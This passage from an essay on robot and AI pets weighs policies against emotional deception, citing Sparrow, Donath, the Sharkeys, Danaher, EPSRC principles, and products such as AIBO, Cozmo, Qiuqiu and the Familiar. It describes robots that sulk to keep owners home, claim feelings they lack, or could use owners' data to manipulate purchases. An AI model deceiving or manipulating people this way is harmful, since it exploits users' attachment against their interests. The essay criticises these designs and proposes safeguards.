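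For a robot pet that probably feels nothing, the policy wouldn't require a cold grey box. People are fond of old cars, and Sparrow allows for such feelings towards robots. It would discourage designs that make people feel guilty or put the robot's supposed needs above their own. Applied to a robot pet, it might lead to changes like these:

| | What makers have done | What would fit the policy better |
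|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Programmed robots to sulk or demand attention when left alone | Have the robot greet people and respond to touch, but settle quietly when they leave |
| Manual | Told owners that an early AIBO could feel joy | Explain that stroking raises a number called "joy", which makes wagging more likely |
| Advertising | Promised "real emotions", in the case of the robot Cozmo | Say that the robot acts pleased |

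The policy would therefore restrict displays of distress more than displays of delight, because a robot's whimper at the door may keep people from going out, while a happy wag mostly prompts a smile.

A mechanical look wouldn't be enough to satisfy a rule against deceiving people. According to Donath, AIBO's designers made it look mechanical partly to lower people's expectations, which made its lifelike movements more impressive.

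*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the policy assumes we can judge a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. This is a serious problem for future machines, but a smaller one for AIBO, which falls well short of moral standing even on fairly generous theories. The policy also implies that if a robot really could suffer, its makers would be wrong to design it so that people treated it as a mere appliance.

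### What makers promise in 2026

Sparrow recorded that early advertising for AIBO called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some descriptions are more careful now. China Daily's caption for iMoochi, a furry AI pet that the phone maker Nubia launched in July 2026, says its eyes "simulate emotions".

But talking pets can make the stronger claim themselves. The same article describes Qiuqiu, a fluffy AI cat in Shanghai that greets its 25-year-old owner as "Mommy" and adds, "I missed you so much." The Sharkeys cite Andreas Matthias's argument that a machine saying "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it lacks the matching mental state. "I missed you" seems to be the same kind of sentence. The owner may hear it as a game, but a pet could say "You're back!" just as warmly without claiming to have missed her.

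The makers of the Familiar, the furry robot due in 2027, promise "a positive, caring presence". Ira Renfrew, one of its founders, told Banino that they have no business model that profits from the time people spend with it. If that remains true once it is on sale, it is a good answer to Donath's question about whose purposes a robot serves. Since the Familiar is supposed to recognise its owners' moods, buyers should also ask who else can see that information.

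Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, has published principles that address part of the problem. One is that nobody should design robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature" should be transparent. This would help someone who mistook Paro for a seal more than the child who said that Robovie was "just a robot" but had feelings, because that child already knew it was a machine. A useful notice would also have to mention feelings.

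The Sharkeys doubt that a robot could prevent attachment by constantly repeating that it has no emotions, and they think the reminders might spoil the comfort that some patients get from it. They would rather require manufacturers, as with medicines, to show that a robot for babies, young children or vulnerable old people is beneficial before selling it for that use. They also suggest limits on exaggerated advertising and laws to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate what they buy.

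Danaher mentions another legal model, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. If that duty applied to robot pets, a company could sell a dog that wags its tail when its owner comes home, but not one that uses the wagging against the owner's interests.
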